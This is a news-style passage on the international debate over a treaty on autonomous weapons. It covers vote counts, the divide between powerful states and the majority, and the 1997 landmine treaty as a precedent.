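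Fewer states support a binding treaty than the vote of 163 suggests. That resolution asked for "an instrument", which need not be legally binding. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 supporters of binding rules midway through the conference. If all 98 belong to the convention, they make up about three quarters of its members. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that some countries had the power and some had the majority.

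The majority could write a treaty without the others, as states did with landmines in 1997 after the same convention had failed to ban them. That would avoid the veto and might make the weapons harder to justify publicly. But the United States, Russia and Israel would probably stay out, as all three did with the landmine treaty. Several countries near Russia, including Finland and Poland, have since left that treaty because they want mines for their defence. Ukraine, already under attack by Russian drones, would face a similar choice over autonomous weapons.
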